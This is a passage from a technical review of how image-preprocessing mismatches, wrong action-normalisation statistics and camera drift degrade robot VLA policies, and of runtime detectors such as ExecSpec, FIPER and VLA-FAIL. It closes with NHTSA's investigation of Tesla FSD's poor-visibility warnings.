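The last figure comes from a rule in *Mind the Gap* (2025), a comparison of AI chips. Two outputs a and b count as equal if

|a − b| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 · |b|

For values between −1 and 1, the rule allows a difference of at most 0.0006. One grey level on that scale is 1/127.5, or about 0.0078, 13 times as much. The rule therefore suits checks of normalisation, but it would flag almost any change of decoder.

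To set a tolerance for decoding and resizing, a group can run the reference pipeline with two libraries known to work equally well, measure how much their output images differ, and set the tolerance just above that difference. The previous section's ResNet-50 did equally well on images from Pillow and OpenCV, so the difference between those two decoders could set its tolerance. FFmpeg's images, on which it did worse, should fall outside that tolerance. These results do not establish a tolerance for a robot policy, which may depend on details that a classifier can ignore.

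An average error can also hide a small but important difference. Suppose the reference turns a thin white cable into a dark grey line one pixel wide, with a value of 64, and the robot's resizing method loses it. In an image 224 pixels wide, the line covers one pixel in 224, so the root-mean-square error is only 1.7% of the range, although the error along the line is 25%. The largest error anywhere in the image reveals the loss, but harmless differences at sharp edges can also raise it, so it helps to display the difference between the two arrays as a picture. If the cable is visible in that picture, the tolerance is too loose for a robot that handles cables.

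A group can get closer to what matters by comparing the actions that the policy produces from the two versions of each image. *vla.cpp* (2026), which presents software for running VLAs, uses two measures for this, where A is the list of actions from the new code and Â is the list from the reference:

largest error = max |Aᵢ − Âᵢ|, relative error = ‖A − Â‖ / ‖Â‖

The tool tests the code that runs the network, so it keeps the image processing the same on both sides. The same measures work if the network stays the same and the preprocessing changes. The tool also fixes the random noise from which many VLAs generate their actions. Otherwise, two runs on identical images would give different actions, and these random differences could hide a preprocessing fault.

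A relative error of 1% is 5 mm if the action is a target position half a metre away, but only 0.1 mm if the action is a step of 1 cm. The tolerance should therefore be in millimetres and degrees, and depend on how precise the task is. Small differences in every action can still add up over a rollout, so *vla.cpp* leaves the effect on behaviour to be measured in full rollouts.

Even a careful comparison may not reproduce a published score. After Choi and colleagues supplied the missing robot state that GR00T needs, the model's success rate in their simulator rose from zero to 59.7%, still 8 points below the published figure. The remaining gap could come from chance, the simulator or a mismatch they did not find.

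### Saving the preprocessing with the model

Mismatches are less likely if a group releases its preprocessing with its model, in a form other people's code can load. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source library for robot learning, does this with processor pipelines, which are lists of steps such as normalising values or converting the instruction into tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Processors*, saving a pipeline creates a readable file that lists the steps and their settings, plus separate files for any stored numbers, such as means and standard deviations. Loading these files rebuilds the pipeline.

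A user can override the saved settings. The loader rejects an override for a step that doesn't exist, which catches typing errors in step names, but it cannot check whether a new value is right for the model.

These pipelines also make the step-by-step comparison easier. Hugging Face's *Debug Your Processor Pipeline* describes a function that returns the data after each step, so a short loop can compare two pipelines. Users can attach functions, called hooks, that run before or after every step during normal operation. A hook could save the arrays for one frame every hour. LeRobot can check that a pipeline produces data with the expected names and shapes, but that check would miss swapped colours.

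Until September 2025, LeRobot stored the normalisation statistics inside the model's weights. Loading the weights also loaded the right statistics, and the model normalised its own input. The library now keeps the statistics in the pipelines. AdilZouitine (2025), who proposed the change, listed reusable steps, better debugging tools and easier switching between robots and datasets among its benefits. The change also makes normalisation a separate step that users can inspect.

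The drawback is that the weights can now be separated from the statistics. In *I would like to know the normalization parameters of the base model*, a question on Hugging Face's website, a user wanted to run the base version of π0.5 without LeRobot. The release contained the weights, a configuration file and descriptions of both pipelines, but the user could not find the statistics for the robot's state and actions. The base model may not have a single correct set, since groups normally fine-tune it on data from their own robot. The user asked whether the statistics from a version fine-tuned on LIBERO would work for testing. They might be enough to check that a converted model computes the same numbers as the original, but using them to move a robot would be risky, as the replay results below show.

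LeRobot handles its own older models more safely. If someone loads a model from before the change, the loader stops with an error and gives the command to convert it. The user therefore has to fix the problem before the robot moves, when it could otherwise have gone unnoticed. Hugging Face's *Backward compatibility* explains that the conversion script extracts the statistics from the weights and saves them as pipelines.

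Some developers build preprocessing into the network, as with the object detector EfficientDet. Qiu and colleagues note that this reduces the chance of a mismatch because app developers have less code to rewrite. The camera code must still supply images in the right format, including colour order and orientation, so mismatches can still occur.

LeRobot keeps conversions for a particular simulator or robot separate from those for a particular model. Hugging Face's *Environment Processors* describes a step that rotates every LIBERO image by 180 degrees to match Hugging Face's version of the dataset. The example code chooses this step based on the simulator's name, not the policy's training data. A policy trained on the vertically flipped version of the data, such as the published model in the orientation test, would need a different step. A saved pipeline therefore needs to include orientation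 as well as normalisation.

### Decoding images in one place

Another way to prevent faults is to have less image-handling code. Normally, each group that connects a policy to a simulator or robot writes its own, so N policies and M robots or simulators can require N × M separate connections, each of which might use a different colour order. *XPolicyLab* (2026) introduces a shared format that requires only one adapter per policy and one program per robot or simulator, or N + M in total. For 42 policies and three test settings, that is 45 pieces of code instead of 126.

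XPolicyLab decodes images in one shared place before they reach any adapter, so every policy receives the same colour order and array layout. Each adapter still handles resizing and normalisation, because these differ between models. This design should prevent decoding mismatches, but not a wrong resizing method or value range. A robot's camera program could also mislabel the blue channel as red before it sends the image.

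The developers test each adapter in stages, starting with the easiest. They check the configuration and scripts, then run the policy with a dummy program in place of the robot, and only then connect it to a simulator or real arm. The dummy run checks that messages, action formats and resets work. As described, neither of the first two stages compares pixel values with those produced by the original training code, so a group would still need to add the replay test.

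In the published evaluation of XPolicyLab, six engineers who had not used it before connected π0.5 to a simulator in three ways. The median time was over five hours from scratch, about two hours with XPolicyLab, and about 30 minutes when an AI coding agent followed XPolicyLab's instructions. It's plausible that shared code also leads to fewer mismatches, but the study did not count them.

### Actions decoded with the wrong statistics

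The same kind of mismatch can occur after the model. Many policies output each part of an action on a normalised scale, and the code then uses statistics from the training data to convert it into a movement:

a = q01 + z · (q99 − q01)

Here z is the policy's output, and q01 and q99 are the values below which 1% and 99% of the training actions fall. An output of 0 therefore gives q01, and an output of 1 gives q99. If the code uses another dataset's statistics (w for wrong, c for correct), the movement changes by

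Δ = (q01ʷ − q01ᶜ) + z · [ (q99ʷ − q01ʷ) − (q99ᶜ − q01ᶜ) ]

Suppose the correct values are −0.5 and 0.5 and the wrong ones are −0.3 and 0.9. An output of 0.5 should mean no movement, but the robot receives a command of 0.3. The model's weights, images and output are all correct, so checking them would not reveal the fault.

Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, proposed ExecSpec, a check for differences between the intended normalisation statistics and those on the robot. It takes actions from recorded demonstrations, normalises them with the intended statistics, and converts them back twice, once with each set of statistics. It then measures the distance between the results. The check needs neither the model nor a simulator, so it could run every time the robot starts.

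To find out how much such a mistake matters, Tai replayed LIBERO demonstrations in simulation with statistics from related datasets, which someone could easily pick by accident. Tai replayed only demonstrations that succeeded with the correct statistics, and also tested mixtures of the correct and wrong values. The table shows the results when the wrong statistics came from a dataset of longer tasks.

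| Share of the wrong statistics | Goal suite | Spatial suite |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28/28 | 26/26 |
| 25% | 17/28 | 9/26 |
| 50% | 7/28 | 1/26 |
| 75% | 0/28 | 0/26 |
| 100% | 2/28 | 0/26 |

In LIBERO's other two suites, every set of wrong statistics left at most one success out of 28 or 23. The gripper command stayed the same, so the failures came from the arm's movement.

The size of the shift in the actions did not reliably predict the damage. In the Goal suite, one set of statistics shifted the actions by 0.132 on average and left 5 successes out of 28, while another shifted them by 0.152 and left 8. In the Object suite, a shift of 0.147 left none. ExecSpec is therefore better for detecting wrong statistics than for estimating how much harm they will do. The right statistics give a difference of zero apart from rounding, so any clear difference is a reason to stop.

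These results are weaker evidence than tests with a live policy. A replay sends a fixed list of movements, whatever happens to the arm. If each movement is 2 mm too long, the hand is 200 mm off after 100 steps. A live policy receives a new image after it has moved and can correct some of the error. If it corrects half of the error at each step, the same fault leaves the hand only about 4 mm off. A live policy could also do worse, because the error may take the arm to positions that were not in the policy's training data.

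Tai used replay because it isolates the statistics from everything else that can make a policy fail. The results show that wrong statistics alone can turn a successful sequence of movements into a failure, but they don't measure how often a live policy would fail.

A software update can cause a similar fault. LeRobot changed how it calibrates the SO-100 and SO-101 arms, moving the zero position of two joints by 90 degrees and reversing the direction of one. Recordings from before the change now replay incorrectly, and policies trained on them need their inputs and outputs converted. Hugging Face advises replaying an old recording first to find the right conversion, then adding that conversion to the code that runs the policy. Replay works well for this because running the policy could partly correct the error and make it harder to notice.

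Tai recommends that every released policy come with a list of the settings it depends on. The list would include identifying codes for the weights and statistics, the image preprocessing, the camera orientation, the meaning of the gripper command, whether actions are positions or steps, and how often the robot carries them out. A group could also include a few raw frames and the arrays that its training code produces from them. Anyone who deployed the policy could then run those frames through their own preprocessing and compare the results with the arrays, without the original code.

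### Faults that a perfect match leaves hidden

Even if the robot's code matches the reference exactly, the reference itself may be wrong. Qiu and colleagues point out that developers often have to write their own reference pipeline, and may base it on the same mistaken assumption as the app. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a rebuilt model whose outputs were bit-for-bit identical to those of the released one. The audit also found two defects in the released pipeline, which an exact copy would have reproduced. Finding them required reading the source code line by line and comparing the gradients that the two programs computed in training, because the configuration file would not have revealed them.

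If a model was trained on images with a preprocessing mistake, the robot's code often has to reproduce that mistake. For example, if the training images had red and blue swapped, the robot's code must swap them too. A library update or later edit may have changed the reference pipeline since training. The best way to check is to run the original frames through it and compare the results with arrays saved during training, just before they entered the model. If they match, the pipeline is a sound reference for checking the robot's code.

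The check also covers only the processing done after the frames are saved. If the software has confused the wrist camera with the external one, the saved frames have the wrong labels, but both programs process them in the same way, so the check misses the mistake. A quick way to find it is to cover one lens and see which array turns black.

Running both preprocessing programs on the same frames and comparing the outputs cannot reveal changes that occur before preprocessing, such as a new lamp, a knocked camera or a switch from locked to automatic exposure. Matching programs will still produce identical outputs, even though the frames are unlike those used in training. Detecting these changes requires comparing the robot's images with the training images.

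## Can a robot detect while it runs that its images differ from training?

Simple software can detect many changes in a robot's images, but predicting whether a change will make the robot fail is much harder. In a simulation study, distances between image features ranked new set-ups by risk for four of five policies, but as a pass/fail test they beat a constant guess for only one. Recent detectors that also monitor the policy's actions usually catch most failures, but they can raise false alarms in up to about a third of successful rollouts.

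### Camera settings and image statistics

The easiest check is to compare the camera's settings at the start of each session with values saved during the demonstrations. On Linux, one command lists these settings for an ordinary USB camera. Cowling ran it after the SO-101 rollouts and found that both cameras had an option switched on that lets them lower their frame rate. The drivers leave this option off by default, so something had switched it on at an unknown time before the experiment. A list saved with the demonstrations would have shown whether the option was also on when the training images were recorded.

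Settings don't reveal everything. In automatic mode, the list may not include the shutter time that the camera has chosen, and no setting changes when somebody smudges the lens. The next check therefore measures the images themselves. For brightness, contrast, saturation, colour ratios or sharpness, a program can calculate

z = |m − μ| / σ

where m is the value for the current rollout, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the training episodes. If training brightness averaged 158 with a standard deviation of 3, a rollout at 170 has z = 4 and deserves a look. If the group recorded every demonstration in one afternoon, σ will be tiny and almost any other day will look abnormal.

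These averages also depend on what happens during the rollout. In Cowling's low-light tests, rollouts with brighter front images succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.40 over 40 rollouts). Cowling attributes this to the arm's position, the ball's movement and the length of the rollout, and suggests measuring the first frame instead, before any of these can differ.

A similar check can reveal timing faults. If a camera slows down, the software receives the same image more than once. Cowling counted repeated frames while the scene was moving. On the front camera, they rose from 10% to 13% of frames in low light, whereas a halved frame rate would have given about 50%.

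An image's average brightness, contrast and colour stay the same if it is upside down, and they may barely change if somebody knocks the camera. The robot can detect both problems by moving to its start position and comparing the view with a photo saved during training.

### Drift tests

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of measurements could have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

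D = max over v of |F_train(v) − F_new(v)|

Here F(v) is the share of rollouts whose brightness, for example, is v or lower. With n training episodes and m new rollouts, the test reports a difference at the 5% level if D exceeds about

1.36 · √((n + m) / (n · m))

For 20 training episodes and 10 new rollouts, this limit is 0.53. If six of the ten new rollouts are darker than every training episode, D is at least 0.6, so the test reports a shift.

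Using one number per rollout avoids treating neighbouring video frames as independent measurements. These frames are nearly identical, so 900 of them contain far less information than 900 independent images. If each of those rollouts had 900 frames and the test counted every frame separately, the limit would fall to 0.018 and the test would report a shift almost every time.

Testing more measurements raises the chance of a false alarm. Six statistics for each of two cameras make 12 tests, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Dividing each test's 5% false-alarm rate by 12 corrects for this, but it raises the limit for D from 0.53 to 0.68, so the tests miss smaller shifts.

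Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared several methods of detecting dataset shift for image classifiers in *Failing Loudly*. The best method ran the images through an already trained classifier and compared its outputs. A robot policy has no class outputs, but its encoder features can serve a similar purpose. The test needs a batch of rollouts, so it is more useful at the end of a work shift than during a grasp.

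### Distances between encoder features

Hwang and colleagues tested whether encoder features can predict trouble before the robot moves. In LIBERO simulations, they changed the gripper, arm, cameras or controller of the robot, and for one policy the lighting. For each new set-up, they took the first image of 20 rollouts and passed it through the policy's own preprocessing and vision encoder. They averaged the encoder's output into one list of numbers per camera, f(x), and compared it with the list for the same task and starting arrangement in the training set-up:

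d = average over the 20 pairs of [ 1 − cos( f(x_new), f(x_train) ) ]

The cosine depends on the angle between the two lists, so d is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, so d is 0.04.

The group then measured how well this distance ranked the set-ups by their change in success. A correlation of −1 would mean that a larger distance always went with a larger loss. They also tested whether a distance threshold could predict which set-ups had a statistically significant drop in success, leaving out one set-up at a time and choosing the threshold using the others.

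| Policy | Set-ups | Correlation with change in success | Pass/fail accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 63 | −0.76 | 87% | 79% |
| τ₀-VLA | 49 | −0.61 | 76% | 80% |
| π0.5 | 54 | −0.55 | 76% | 91% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 49 | −0.54 | 69% | 80% |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 0.02 | 61% | 94% |

Even for X-VLA, the advantage over guessing is small, with about 55 correct predictions out of 63 compared with 50. Most set-ups had only 20 rollouts, so some of the errors may come from noisy success rates rather than the features. Hwang and colleagues recommend the distance for deciding which set-ups to test first, but not for approving a robot for use.

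The correlations in the first four rows come from the wrist camera. With the external camera alone, the correlation was −0.38 for X-VLA and between −0.11 and −0.06 for the other three. OpenVLA has no wrist camera, which may explain its result. In 73% to 88% of cases, the distance also identified which camera's view had changed, compared with 50% for a random choice between two cameras.

Oddly, X-VLA was far more sensitive to its external camera than to its wrist camera. It succeeded in 116 of 120 rollouts in the training set-up, 113 with the wrist camera turned by 10 degrees, and 10 with the external camera turned by the same angle. The strong correlation may partly reflect the choice of set-ups, because many had new grippers, which change the wrist image and also sharply reduce success.

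The method also needs images of matching scenes. These are easy to get in simulation, but with a real robot, someone has to put the same objects in the same places. One solution is to photograph a fixed arrangement during training and recreate it each morning.

### What a gripper swap reveals

A new gripper changes both the wrist camera's image and the way the robot touches objects. Hwang and colleagues separated these two effects in simulation. They replaced the training robot's Panda gripper with an industrial one, the OnRobot 2FG7, then combined the look of each gripper with the physics of the other. The table shows successes out of 100.

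| Policy | Panda gripper | 2FG7 gripper | Only the look changed to the 2FG7's | Only the physics changed to the 2FG7's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 89 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| π0.5 | 82 | 1 | 2 | 35 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94 | 16 | 72 | 29 |
| τ₀-VLA | 97 | 13 | 49 | 9 |

For X-VLA and π0.5, the gripper's new appearance alone caused almost total failure. Pasting the Panda's fingers back into the wrist image raised success from 0 to 92 for X-VLA and from 0 to 76 for π0.5. Painting industrial grippers in the Panda's colours did not help, so shape seems to matter more than colour. The perturbation benchmarks described earlier do not test for this weakness.

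For GR00T and τ₀-VLA, the new physics did more harm, and the encoder distance did not reveal it. GR00T's wrist-image distance was 0.002 with the 2FG7's physics and the Panda's look, and 0.004 with a different arm. Yet GR00T succeeded in only 29 of 100 rollouts with the new physics, compared with 99 of 120 with the new arm. A distance threshold low enough to flag the new physics would therefore also have flagged the new arm.

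The two parts of the swap are not completely separate. The 2FG7 is 42 mm longer than the Panda gripper, so switching to its physics also puts the wrist camera further from the object during a grasp.

Features from a first image cannot reveal faults in how the robot carries out commands either. When the group turned the robot's base frame by 15 degrees, π0.5's successes fell from 108 to 25 out of 120, although the first image looked normal. The group detected the fault with six short test movements, by fitting a matrix M that converts each command into the resulting movement and comparing it with M₀, the matrix for the training robot. This comparison measured turns of 5 to 30 degrees to within half a degree. It also gave a correction, M⁻¹M₀, which raised π0.5's successes to 110. It is therefore worth checking how a robot responds to commands as well as checking its images, and a real robot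 could do this at start-up.

### Detectors that monitor the policy's actions

A check on the first image cannot detect anything that happens later in the rollout. Runtime failure detectors calculate a score each time the policy plans new actions and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) used separate detectors for two kinds of failure. One detects erratic behaviour from changes in the planned actions over time, and the other uses a vision-language model to check whether a smoothly moving robot is making progress.

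*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a detector that combines an image score with an action score. For the image score, FIPER adds two small networks to the policy's vision encoder. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to copy the first one's output on images from successful rollouts. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar images, so the difference between the two outputs measures novelty.

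The action score measures how undecided the policy is. Many policies can generate different plans from the same image, so FIPER draws a batch of them, sorts the planned hand positions into bins, and calculates the entropy

H = −Σ p · ln p

where p is the share of plans in each bin. If half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, H is ln 2 = 0.69. If they spread evenly over 16 bins, H is 2.77. The variance could be large in both cases, but only the second suggests that the policy has no clear plan.

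FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores are high over a short time window. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated and two real tasks, such as folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. The table compares the two-score rule with a version that needs only one high score. Alarm times are fractions of the maximum rollout time, averaged over the failures the detector caught.

| Rule and threshold | Failures with an alarm | Successes without an alarm | Average alarm time |
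|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores, sensitive threshold | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both scores, stricter threshold | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Either score, sensitive threshold | 100% | 5% | 2% |

With a 30-second limit, the first version would raise its alarm after about 9 seconds and the second after about 14. Both are early compared with the limit, but the robot may already have dropped something by then. The group also chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across these same tasks, so the results are probably a little optimistic.

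When a robot usually succeeds, most alarms will be false. Suppose it fails in 10 of 100 rollouts. The sensitive version would catch about 9 of the failures but also interrupt about 32 of the 90 successes, so 22% of its alarms would be justified. With the stricter version, 33% would be.

The FIPER experiments created unfamiliar conditions by changing the size, shape or starting position of objects. They did not change the light or the cameras, so the results don't show how well FIPER would detect those changes.

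VLA-FAIL, from Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, raises an alarm when either of two scores is high. The first score is the Mahalanobis distance between the features f just before the policy's output and those of the training data:

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

μ is the average of the training features, and Σ is their covariance, which describes how they vary together. For a single feature, the formula reduces to ((f − μ)/σ)². A reading 0.4 above average therefore scores 16 if the feature's standard deviation in training was 0.1, and only 0.04 if it was 2.

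The second score measures how much the policy changes its plan. A policy might plan 16 actions, carry out eight and then plan again, so the last eight actions of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. The score is the average disagreement between these two sets of actions, divided by how far the new plan moves the hand. A disagreement of 1 cm therefore counts for more during a slow, precise movement than during a fast one.

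The group tested VLA-FAIL on six real-robot tasks, with about 80 rollouts for each policy and task. They set the thresholds using 20 of the successful rollouts.

| Task | X-VLA: failures with an alarm | X-VLA: successes without an alarm | π0.5: failures with an alarm | π0.5: successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 100% | 82% | 86% |
| Drawer | 96% | 93% | 69% | 67% |
| Cups | 96% | 92% | – | – |
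| Kitchen | 100% | 86% | 89% | 88% |
| Stack T | 89% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Mixer | 92% | 83% | 33% | 100% |

The table omits π0.5's results for the cups task because the published figures are identical to X-VLA's for every detector, which is probably a copying mistake. Some of the other percentages are based on very few rollouts. X-VLA almost always failed at Stack T, so its 100% in the second column seems to come from a single success.

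Setting thresholds with 20 rollouts is also fragile. With a 5% target for false alarms, the standard method sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, so one unusual rollout can make the detector much less sensitive. This may be why the feature distance alone caught only 3% of π0.5's failures in the blocks task and 1% in the kitchen task. The disagreement score caught 82% and 89% of those failures.

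The best evidence about visual changes comes from the altered scenes in LIBERO-Plus. VLA-FAIL caught 78% to 94% of π0.5's failures there, depending on the suite. Between 21% and 52% of its alarms came during successful rollouts.

VLA-FAIL is fast enough to run all the time, adding 1 millisecond to π0.5's 77-millisecond computation and 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136. It can miss failures in which the robot stops with high confidence or doesn't follow its instruction, because the features look normal and the plans are consistent with each other. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on it alone for safety around people.

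Some detectors use only the policy's planned actions. *ActProbe* (2026) trained a small network to convert these actions into a probability of failure at each step, and the network raised alarms before failures became visible. Such a detector works even when the policy's internal features are inaccessible, but its alarm doesn't show whether the cause is a new lamp or a slippery object.

### False alarms and delay

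A detector that checks every image needs an extremely low error rate. At 10 images a second, a 1% false-alarm rate per image gives

10 × 60 × 0.01 = 6 false alarms a minute

For no more than one false alarm in an eight-hour shift, the rate would have to be one in 288,000 images.

The usual remedy is windowing, which means acting on several images or plans together. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.01³, or about once every 28 hours. But they tend to come in bursts. Suppose the 1% comes from an operator's white sleeve passing the wrist camera for two seconds at a time. Each burst covers 20 images and occurs about every three minutes, and a rule that requires three abnormal images in a row will trigger an alarm every time. Requiring three seconds of abnormal images would prevent this, but an arm moving at 0.5 m/s could travel 1.5 metres before the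 alarm.

Römer and colleagues found that scores from single moments caused false alarms in most successful rollouts, while using a sliding window greatly reduced false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Adding up scores over the whole rollout could be more accurate, but detection was much slower, and the method worked mainly because failed rollouts last longer.

VLA-FAIL smooths its disagreement score by giving each new value a weight of 10%:

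new score = 0.9 · old score + 0.1 · latest disagreement

If the disagreement jumps from zero to twice the threshold and stays there, the score takes seven plans to reach the threshold, because 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52. For a robot that plans twice a second, that is 3.5 seconds. The feature distance needs no smoothing, so it can often raise an alarm earlier.

Windowing does not help when the shift is real but harmless. For example, the warm tint of the SO-101's normal-light images had no measurable effect on success. In the FIPER tests, a simpler detector that measured only how far image features lay from training examples raised alarms in 76% of successful rollouts. FIPER's scores averaged higher for failures in familiar conditions than for successes in unfamiliar ones, which is why combining the scores helped.

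A change in image statistics alone is a reason to inspect the camera and run some test rollouts before the next shift. An alarm that also involves the robot's actions is a better reason to pause the arm, if pausing is safe and causes little disruption.

### Tesla's warnings about degraded cameras

A car on a motorway cannot safely pause like a robot arm, so a late warning can be as bad as none. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD steers and brakes using only cameras, and a human driver must supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covered about 2.4 million vehicles and examined whether the system reacted properly to poor visibility.

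The investigation now focuses on the software that should detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras. NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD either did not detect the poor visibility in the crashes reviewed or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

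The new stage covers about 3.2 million vehicles and typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA had not announced an outcome by early December 2026. Its latest published step was a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which gave Tesla until 12 August to reply.

The nine crashes don't show how often the warnings fail, because drivers who received a timely warning and took over would not be among them. Tesla's data may also have missed some crashes. The letter therefore asks for the alarm thresholds and the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and cases where the system correctly gave no alarm. It also asks how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility and then to alert the driver. At 30 m/s, a car travels 60 metres during a two-second delay.

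NHTSA also wants to know what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether those changes made the software miss more real cases. It asks about a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even a correct, early detection helps little if the driver doesn't notice the alert.
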